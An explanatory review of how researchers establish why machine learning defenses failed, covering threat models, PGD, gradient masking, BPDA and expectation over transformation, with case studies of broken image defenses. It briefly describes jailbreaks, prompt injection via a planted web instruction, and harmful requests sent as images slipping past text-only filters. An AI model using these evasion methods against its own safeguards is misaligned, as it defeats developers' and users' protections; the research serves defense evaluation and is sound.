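# How researchers establish why a machine learning defense failed

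## What counts as a failed defense, and what must an explanation show?

In machine learning security, a defense is any change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to stop a stated kind of attack. Researchers have published defenses for more than a decade, at first mostly for image classifiers. Many were accepted at good conferences with strong reported test results, and then somebody broke them, sometimes within months. A post-mortem investigates why a defense failed and why its own tests had not shown this.

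### Four kinds of defense

The oldest kind of defense makes a classifier more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. For example, a car's vision system might classify an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, while a driver still sees a stop sign. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) supplied the standard defense, adversarial training, which attacks each image during training and teaches the model the correct label for the altered version.

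A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face recognition system with a backdoor might work normally except that it admits anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Backdoor detectors are meant to catch this before anyone relies on the model. A detector might check whether the training pictures of a single person fall into two separate groups in the model's internal representations, which would suggest that an attacker planted some of them.

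Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A developer could take a chat model that answers expert questions about dangerous pathogens and adjust its weights until it fails a test on the subject.

A filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's input or output without changing the model itself. If it flags the text as unsafe, a stock refusal replaces the answer. Filters are used against two kinds of attack, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to get harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text that makes the model act against its own user, for example a web page with a buried instruction to forward the user's mail. A filter against prompt injection would scan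 the page before the model received it.

### The terms of a claim

Whether a defense has failed depends on what it was claimed to withstand. The threat model defines that claim by stating the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense and requires attacks to stay within it. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a given size under one measure, fooling the model with a different kind of change is useful research but does not break the defense.

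The main division in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute with them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Black-box access varies, since some systems return confidence scores and others only a final answer. Even with black-box access, the guidelines assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

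For images, a single number, the perturbation bound ε, usually limits what the attacker can change. Most commonly, no pixel may change by more than ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual bound is 0.3, so a black pixel may brighten to 0.3 and a white one may darken to 0.7. For color photographs, the bound is typically 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

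Attacks on language models have no counterpart to ε. An attack on an image classifier is interesting only if the altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but a harmful answer is harmful whatever the user typed. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers therefore allow almost any text as an attack. Success is also harder to define. A second language model usually judges whether an answer was harmful, and many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when its content is useless to an attacker.

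Evaluations of defenses often report two scores. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the allowed limits. If one attack fools the model on half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but robust accuracy is zero. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because trying another attack can lower it but never raise it.

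The result of an evaluation therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of attacks. A static test set is a fixed collection of known attacks that researchers reuse against every defense. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it more strictly, as an attack constructed after the defense has been completely specified. If researchers then modify the defense, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and they need a new one. Random testing is no substitute for adaptive attacks, because a system that fails on one in a billion inputs will pass a million random trials about 99.9% of the time, and an attacker needs only one input that fails.

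### Projected gradient descent

The usual search for adversarial images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise it. The attacker picks a random starting point within ε of the original image and computes the gradient there. Every pixel then moves a small step in its loss-raising direction. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the attacker sets it back to the limit. Then the cycle repeats, for anything from a handful of rounds to a thousand or more. For a per-pixel bound, one round is

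xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

where xₜ is the image after t rounds, y its true label, L the loss, ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the pixels, α the step size, and Proj the operation that brings the image back within ε of the original. Take a pixel at brightness 100 with a bound of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward and the search starts from the original value, the pixel reaches 108 after four rounds and stays there.

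Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with θ for the model's parameters and δ for any change within the bound. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the result. Their reason for trusting PGD was empirical. For a few images they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better. Their hardened model for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. That is a modest figure next to what many later papers reported.

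PGD depends on the gradient pointing in a useful direction. A failed run shows only that this search found no adversarial example, not that none exists. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them.

### The record

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and that a year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, depended on gradients that misled the attack. Researchers responded by testing their defenses harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses published with an adaptive evaluation rose from close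 to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined. In May 2024, writing about his attack on a defense called Sabre in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini put his own total at over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0% after he changed one line of code. Researchers broke twelve defenses for language models in 2025. By then, an ensemble of AI agents had also broken 37% of the real-world implementations in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI can break defenses.

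None of these tallies is a failure rate, because people who break defenses choose their targets. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs partly because each illustrated a different idea. Some defenses have also held up, with limitations. Adversarial training still works within the threat model it was built for, but it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Certified defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, typically for changes too small to see.

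### Two questions that a break leaves open

If an attack within the threat model reduces a defense's robust accuracy from a published 80% to 5%, the published claim is false. One such attack is enough because, as *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes, a defense paper implicitly makes a claim about all attacks, while an attack paper claims only that one exists. But the break explains very little. An explanation must show why the defense did not stop the attack and why the defense paper's own evaluation indicated that it would.

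Whether a defense works and whether its original evaluation was sound are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A technique may have some merit even if its evaluation was very poor. Tramèr and colleagues say they were judging the original evaluations and did not wish to claim that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever", although in most of their cases accuracy did fall to that of an undefended or baseline model. An evaluation can also be accurate about the attacks it used while the defense fails against a stronger one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several published jailbreak defenses, some of which had faced only a search for suffixes that did not have to read naturally. The new attack searches for fluent text and targets the quantity that each defense computes. The paper presents its results as the outcome of that test, not as a correction of the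 original papers.

Sometimes an attack breaks an implementation that differs from the published defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled 51 implementations of defenses for *AutoAdvExBench* and warned readers not to treat a successful attack on any of them as a definitive break, because these versions might be simplified or badly tuned.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, lists general reasons for bad evaluations: the task is difficult, qualified reviewers are scarce, and an author who has spent six months on a defense would have nothing to publish after breaking it. These reasons are plausible and might explain why flawed evaluations are common, but they cannot explain why one particular paper reported 80%, since authors with the same incentives sometimes get it right.

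Researchers also dispute whether such breaks matter. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the usual threat model is far too generous to attackers. Their example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attack assumes a staff member who has full access to the detection model and, in its weaker version, knows about 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 requests in a week. This is a fair criticism where deployment is concerned, and a good reason to defend whole systems as well as models. But a defense that claims robustness under the generous threat model still fails if an attack breaks it under that model, and all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke claimed white-box robustness.

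### When a cause counts as shown

The standard for naming a cause comes from ordinary debugging. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred, and proves one by running the program twice with a single difference. In one example, a short input file crashed a widely used compiler. Zeller's algorithm deleted pieces of the file, tracked which deletions mattered, and after 21 tests had isolated the characters "+1.0", whose removal stopped the crash. Philosophers have a related idea that causes are handles for manipulating effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* summarizes it.

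A proposed cause of a defense's failure has support when changing only that factor changes the result and rival explanations predict a different outcome. Researchers tend to omit the second condition.

Suppose a team publishes an image defense that rounds every pixel to one of sixteen brightness levels before classification. They attack it with 20 rounds of PGD and report 80% robust accuracy. A second team gets 5% and concludes that the first team's attack was too short. But the second team ran 1,000 rounds and also computed the gradient as though the rounding were absent, because the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Either change could account for the drop. Running 1,000 rounds with the rounding's own gradient left in place would help separate the two explanations, but neither team has done this. Accuracy should collapse if the first attack was too short, but stay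 near 80% if the zero gradient gave the attack no direction to follow.

| Robust accuracy (invented) | 20 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the rounding | 80% | 80% |
| Gradient as if there were no rounding | 9% | 5% |

On their own, the extra rounds achieve nothing. The useless gradient explains why the first evaluation went wrong, and the length of the attack accounts for the last four points of the drop in accuracy. Testing all four combinations also shows whether the two changes matter only together. If accuracy had dropped only when both were made, neither alone would have been the cause.

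That answers the question about the evaluation. To answer the one about the defense, the investigators need an ablation, which means removing or replacing one component while holding the rest fixed. Suppose they remove the rounding and the bare classifier scores 4% under the same attack. The rounding then added only about one percentage point. It may have added so little because a small change can move a pixel near the boundary between two levels into the next level. That is a new causal claim and needs its own test, such as an attack that can change only pixels far from any boundary. If the explanation is right, that attack should fail.

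Zeller's compiler example shows two limits of the method. Deleting "+1.0" stopped the crash, but the defect was in the compiler, not in those characters. A change that restores the result identifies a cause, but it doesn't establish what the authors should have done differently. Deleting only the "+" produced a syntax error, which was neither a crash nor a success, so he learned nothing from that test. Similarly, removing part of a defense can leave a model that no longer works at all.

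A causal test also requires a working implementation of the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times longer re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defenses than attacking them. When Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code from 211 defense papers for their benchmark, they got the code from 46 to work. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing documentation, and researchers would have to rebuild those defenses before running a causal test on them.

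When a defense appears to succeed, the refusals may come from the defense or from the model's own training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two for filters placed in front of models that accept both text and pictures. When a filter blocks a request, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed sentence, so they could count its refusals separately from the model's. They sent one model 100 harmful requests as pictures of text, and got 100 refusals with a filter that accepts images and 91 with a text-only filter. Those totals make both filters look good, but the image filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals and the text-only filter produced none of the 91.

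A test by Zhang and colleagues on a second model rules out poor recognition of harm as the reason the text-only filter failed. They changed only whether the requests arrived as text or as a picture of the same words. The filter blocked all 100 requests sent as text and none sent as pictures. It has no image input, and the test software discarded the picture before calling the filter, so training it on more examples of harmful requests would not have helped.

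## Which published results show that an evaluation must be wrong?

Sometimes a defense's results tables are enough to show that its evaluation is wrong, and reading them takes far less work than rebuilding the defense to test it. Robust accuracy follows a few rules that hold for every model. If published results violate one of these rules, the attack must have missed adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues collected these checks in their 2019 guidelines, and several date back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

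### Accuracy at ε = 0.5

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel is further than 0.5 from mid-gray:

|x − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every x in [0, 1]

At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every test image into the same plain gray square. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, which is right for one image in ten when ten classes are equally common. So robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot exceed about 10% on MNIST or CIFAR-10, even against an attacker who doesn't use gradients.

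If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, they can turn every image into the same gray square, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. A paper that reports 40% at this bound therefore overstates accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. Its result at ε = 0.1 might still be right, because the attacker can't turn every image gray with changes that small. But papers normally use the same attack at both bounds, and an attack that failed to find the gray square at 0.5 is poor evidence that no adversarial examples exist at 0.1.

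The limits are looser when a change is measured in other ways, such as by the number of pixels altered. Bafna and colleagues claimed that their 2018 defense kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit, so Tramèr and colleagues considered the claim improbable, though not impossible. They ran an existing attack on the whole defense and had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool it, about the same as for a model with no defense.

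### The error-correcting-codes defense

*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposed a defense based on the codes engineers use to send data over noisy lines. The model gives each class a codeword, for example 16 bits long, instead of the single output per class that an ordinary classifier has. Several separate networks each predict a few of the bits, and the model picks the class whose codeword best matches the prediction. Any two codewords in the 16-bit code differ in eight places, so an attacker who flips one or two bits should achieve little.

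Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against ε, and their MNIST model still had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. They cited the gray-square argument to explain why accuracy dropped steeply around that point. They took the further fall toward zero as "crucial evidence" that the defense did not rely on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. It should have fallen to 10% or below by 0.5, which is a much stronger requirement than eventually reaching zero. NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper, and the meta-review credits it with "very promising results" and does not mention the problem.

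Tramèr and colleagues then read the code. Each network's output went through an S-shaped function that squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. The program took the logarithm of the result, converted it into class probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. When a network is very confident, the squeezed value can be so close to 0 or 1 that rounding destroys the gradient. The researchers suspected that this rounding error was the cause. To test this, they removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm, and replaced the loss with one less sensitive to such errors.

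On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, the repaired attack reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted every search five times, and kept any adversarial example found along the way.

This is good evidence that the original attack had a gradient problem, but it doesn't show that the instability caused it. The first repair changed several things at once, and the new loss alone might have helped. The impossible figure came from MNIST, while the reported break was on CIFAR-10. Rerunning the MNIST curve with only the numerical fix would have tested whether the instability explained the impossible figure.

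### Comparing one attack with another

The remaining checks mostly compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can. The stronger attacker should never do worse. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a set of CIFAR-10-style results in which every comparison comes out as it should:

| Comparison | Why the order is fixed | Reported accuracy |
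|---|---|---|
| 1 step, then 20 steps of PGD | The longer attack could make the same single change and stop | 76.31%, then 43.65% |
| Black-box, then white-box | A white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge | 59.17%, then 43.65% |
| ε = 8, 16, 32 and 64 (out of 255) | Every change within a small bound is also within a larger one | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49%, 0% |
| No limit (ε = 255/255) | Any image can become any other image | 0% |
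| Random changes to images on which PGD failed | A search with gradients should beat blind guessing | No adversarial examples in 100 tries per image |

Strictly, these rules apply only to the best possible attack of each kind. A 20-step search can get stuck where one large step would have succeeded. If the one-step attack does better, both results may have been recorded accurately, but the 20-step figure is not the model's robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on images where a black-box attack succeeds. They also warn that black-box attacks do badly against models with built-in randomness, so such a defense can pass the comparison because both attacks are weak.

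Accuracy should not rise under attack either, since the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Verma and Swami list one MNIST model with 99.48% accuracy on ordinary images and 100% under two of the attacks. The rise may only reflect a small sample. All the scores for those two attacks are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, and a model with 99.48% accuracy would classify 100 random images without a mistake more than half the time. A rise in accuracy reveals an error only if both figures come from the same images.

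The rule about unlimited attacks must also be applied carefully outside image classification. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) re-tests a malware detector called PAD-SMA. In earlier tests, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the size of the change had succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. A sound attack on an image classifier could not do that badly, but a malware author has to keep the program working, so even an unlimited attack is not guaranteed to succeed every time. The low figure was still a reason to suspect the earlier attacks were weak. An attack built for features that are either present or absent succeeded 94.56% of the time without a limit, and 89.79% with at most 50 changed features.

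Some results are odd but not impossible. Pang and colleagues reported in 2019 that their group of deliberately diverse models had 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, against 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. One of their attacks also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where the search starts. Tramèr and colleagues suspected from these results that the attacks had stopped too early, and found that they had run for only ten steps. This explanation was still a hypothesis, which they could not confirm from the reported numbers alone.

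### Flawed evaluations that pass

Passing these checks doesn't show that a defense's gradients are sound, though many authors conclude that it does. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and unlimited attacks reduced accuracy to zero. It concludes that the defense does not obfuscate gradients. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues measured the defense's robust accuracy at 32.32% with the original attack and 0.71% with a stronger one.

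*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defenses that passed all five standard checks even though their accuracy under PGD was 20 to 27 points too high. PGD increases a loss with two parts, one that depends on the score of the right class and one that depends on the scores of the wrong classes. In these models, the gradient of one part can be much larger than that of the other. The search still makes progress, but in a poor direction, so none of the usual symptoms appear. More restarts and steps hardly help. For one of the four defenses, 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, while an attack that handled the two parts separately lowered it to 45.07%.

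That result undermines a common argument. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra steps and restarts barely reduced its defense's accuracy, and treats this as a sign that the defense is free of gradient obfuscation. But the model that stayed above 70% would have passed the same check. The paper's tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, are better evidence, because AutoAttack measured 36.46% on that earlier model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack's creators ran it on more than 50 defended models and got lower accuracy in all but one case.

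Randomness can also hide a problem. Rakin and colleagues reported that their defense, which adds random noise inside the network, showed none of the five warning signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with and without this noise. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy model's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so it was less robust than the model without noise.

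### Planting an adversarial example

Consistent results are weak evidence that an evaluation is correct, so Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly, with what programmers would call a unit test. They change the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the original attack finds it.

For each test image, the researchers keep the whole network except its last layer. In most experiments, they generate 999 randomly altered copies well within the allowed bound and one copy at its edge, with every pixel changed by the full ε. They then train a new two-class last layer to separate the edge copy from the original and the other 999 copies. They skip the image if the layer can't do this perfectly. Otherwise, the edge copy is an adversarial example by construction. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds this copy or any other that changes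 the answer, and the pass mark is 0.95. They also try random guessing to check that the test isn't too easy.

They liken a failed test to a faulty line in a mathematical proof, which discredits the proof without showing that the theorem is false.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed, including that of the error-correcting-codes defense. Nobody had yet broken two of the eleven. One was a 2021 defense by Sarkar and colleagues, and the attack in its original evaluation scored 0.04. The score didn't identify the problem, so Zimmermann and colleagues read the code and found that some layers kept updating their statistics, which changed the model while the attack ran. They froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.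 Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which rejects inputs that look adversarial. An attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. A detector tuned for the original task may reject almost nothing in the modified one, so an attack aimed only at the classifier could pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a second version of the test in which the attack must find an example that the detector flags. The original attack was aimed only at the classifier and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

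Two flawed evaluations passed the unit test. In the first, of a defense by Sen and colleagues, the attack pushed images away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The unit test can't detect this flaw because the rebuilt model is always correct before the attack starts. In the second, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test any harder.

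The test rejected eleven of the thirteen original evaluations. All thirteen were flawed, so this result doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. The nearest evidence is that four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test. Those four were strong enough to disprove the published claims, but probably not the strongest possible.

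## How is gradient masking told apart from real robustness?

Two image classifiers can both keep 80% accuracy under the same PGD attack for different reasons. One may have no adversarial examples within ε of the images it still classifies correctly, while the other may have many that the attack missed because the model's gradient didn't lead to them. Researchers tell these cases apart by running the attack again with a better gradient on the unchanged model. Any new adversarial examples it finds are ones the first attack missed.

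### Three ways to lose a gradient

Some models end up with misleading gradients as a side effect of training. In other cases, the design of the defense guarantees misleading gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this second case obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described three mechanisms behind it.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, either because the defense contains an operation with no usable derivative or because of rounding errors. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a minimal example, a staircase function that rounds every pixel value:

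h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

With c = 255, the staircase changes an image about as little as saving it in an 8-bit format does, but it stops PGD from moving, just like the rounding step in the earlier invented defense. Measuring robustness without running an attack can have the same problem. CLEVER, the subject of Goodfellow's paper, is a score that estimates robustness from gradients at random points near an image. With the staircase in front of an undefended network, those gradients would all be zero, and the CLEVER score would indicate that the network is extremely robust.

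Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random choice learns little about the gradient for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network many times in a row, using each output as the next input. The attacker computes the gradient by multiplying the derivatives of all these steps, and the product can become extremely small or extremely large.

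Of the seven ICLR 2018 defenses that relied on these mechanisms, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six completely and one partially. The other two defenses in the study used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their claimed robustness. One of the seven fits this classification poorly. The researchers list it, a detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbors, under shattered gradients, but they didn't need to repair a gradient to show its weakness. It misses adversarial examples on which the classifier is very confident, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

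### How a very confident model loses its gradient

Rounding errors can shatter a gradient even in a model with no unusual components. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. Its gradient with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the right class.

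Suppose a model has two classes and gives the right one a logit of 60 and the wrong one −60, a gap of 120. The wrong class's probability is then

e⁻¹²⁰ / (1 + e⁻¹²⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵³

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to zero and the right class's to exactly 1. Both parts of the gradient are then zero, which makes the gradient for every pixel zero. PGD stays at its starting point, and the model scores as robust on this image at any ε.

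| | Original logits | Logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the classes | 120 | 1.2 |
| Wrong class's probability in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gradient for the right and wrong logits | 0 and 0 | −0.23 and 0.23 |
| Predicted class | Right | Right |

Dividing both logits by 100 restores the gradient. It can't change the prediction, because the larger logit stays larger. The division also makes the pixel gradients a hundred times smaller, but PGD uses only their signs.

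*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that rounding also distorts the gradient at much smaller gaps. Computers can store extremely small numbers in 32 bits, but they can't distinguish 1 from 1.00000001. Above a gap of about 16.6, the right class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient for its logit becomes zero. The gradient for the wrong class's logit stays nonzero up to a gap of about 88, or about 103 if the hardware keeps the very smallest numbers, a cutoff that *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives. Barron and colleagues were studying training, but attacks use the same formula. At a gap of 50, an attack would still get a gradient for raising the wrong class's logit but none for lowering the right class's, and a check for zero gradients would not detect the problem.

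The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. They trained a network on the class probabilities of another network, dividing all logits by a "temperature" of up to 100 during training but not when the network was in use. To compensate for the division, the network learns to produce logits about a hundred times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the total size of the logits for an average image at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The original attack had succeeded on 0.45% of attempts. After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again and made two other changes, it succeeded on 96.4%. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on a network without the defense, so distillation added no protection that they could measure.

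The vanishing gradient may not be the whole explanation. The original attack, as published, used gradients of the logits, which don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner argued that this version failed because it gave equal weight to every logit, including ones far too low to affect the prediction. They switched to gradients of the probabilities, and needed the division only after that change. But the researchers who designed the attack told Carlini and Wagner that they had already used the probabilities for distilled networks. If so, the vanishing gradient would explain the original result directly.

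*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, found the same problem in a 2019 defense by Atzmon and colleagues. The defense's gradient was zero for almost every pixel until the researchers divided the logits. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that PGD left this defense with 79.12% accuracy when they used the original logits and 40.15% when they divided the logits by the gap between the top two classes. AutoAttack left it with 39.77%.

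Yu and colleagues regard such rounding errors as a fundamental reason why PGD overestimates robustness, but their own results suggest that severe cases are rare. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models they tested at ε = 8/255, the same division lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Even these small drops may not come from rounding alone. With ten classes, dividing the logits also changes how much weight the loss gives each wrong class, which can change the attack's direction.

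### Zero gradients in ballot readers

That ambiguity disappears with only two classes. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of model to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. None had a defense, yet when the researchers attacked one of them, a standard image network called ResNet-20, the gradient was zero on the first step for all 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles.

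Researchers traced the zero gradients to the last layer by redoing its arithmetic by hand for two similar-looking images. The image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6 produced a zero gradient, while the one with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 did not. For the first image, the wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent a value that small only with reduced precision, and some hardware rounds such values to zero.

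Mahmood and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the plain difference between the two logits. In exact arithmetic this would have changed nothing. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−gap)), so it rises whenever the gap shrinks. Its gradient always has the same signs as the gradient of the logit difference, and the attack uses only the signs. Any difference between the two results must therefore come from rounding. On a simple linear model, which never had a zero gradient, both losses gave the same accuracy at every ε. On ResNet-20 they gave very different results:

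| Accuracy of ResNet-20 under attack | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear marks, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on clear marks, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Trained on clear and ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Trained on clear and ambiguous marks, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

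Rounding masked the gradient in both versions of the network. In the version trained on ambiguous marks, it also hid adversarial examples at the smallest ε. The version trained only on clear marks still had 100% accuracy at 8/255 after the repair, so it may really be robust at that bound.

### Repairing the attack's gradient

Changing the loss doesn't help if the defense itself contains a step with no useful derivative. For this case, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the defense first applies an operation g, such as JPEG compression, and then runs a classifier f. Since g is supposed to leave the image looking almost the same, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

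∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the whole defense forward but computes the gradient as though g were absent, as in the rounding example. If g changes the image more than rounding does, the attacker replaces g's derivative with the derivative of a similar smooth function.

An ICLR 2018 defense called thermometer encoding shows how this works. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold and is flat everywhere else. For the gradient only, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each jump with a ramp:

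min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

where l is the number of levels and k/l the threshold of the kth digit. On a network with the encoding alone, the original attack had left 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and theirs left 0%.

The defense's developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding made the model less robust. The researchers think this happened because adversarial training had used the weaker attack, and the model never learned to resist a better one.

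For random defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This is expectation over transformation, or EoT. If t is a random transformation of the image, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k samples:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Xie and colleagues' defense resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of sizes and borders and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attack drew new combinations throughout its search and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the model got that image wrong ten times out of ten.

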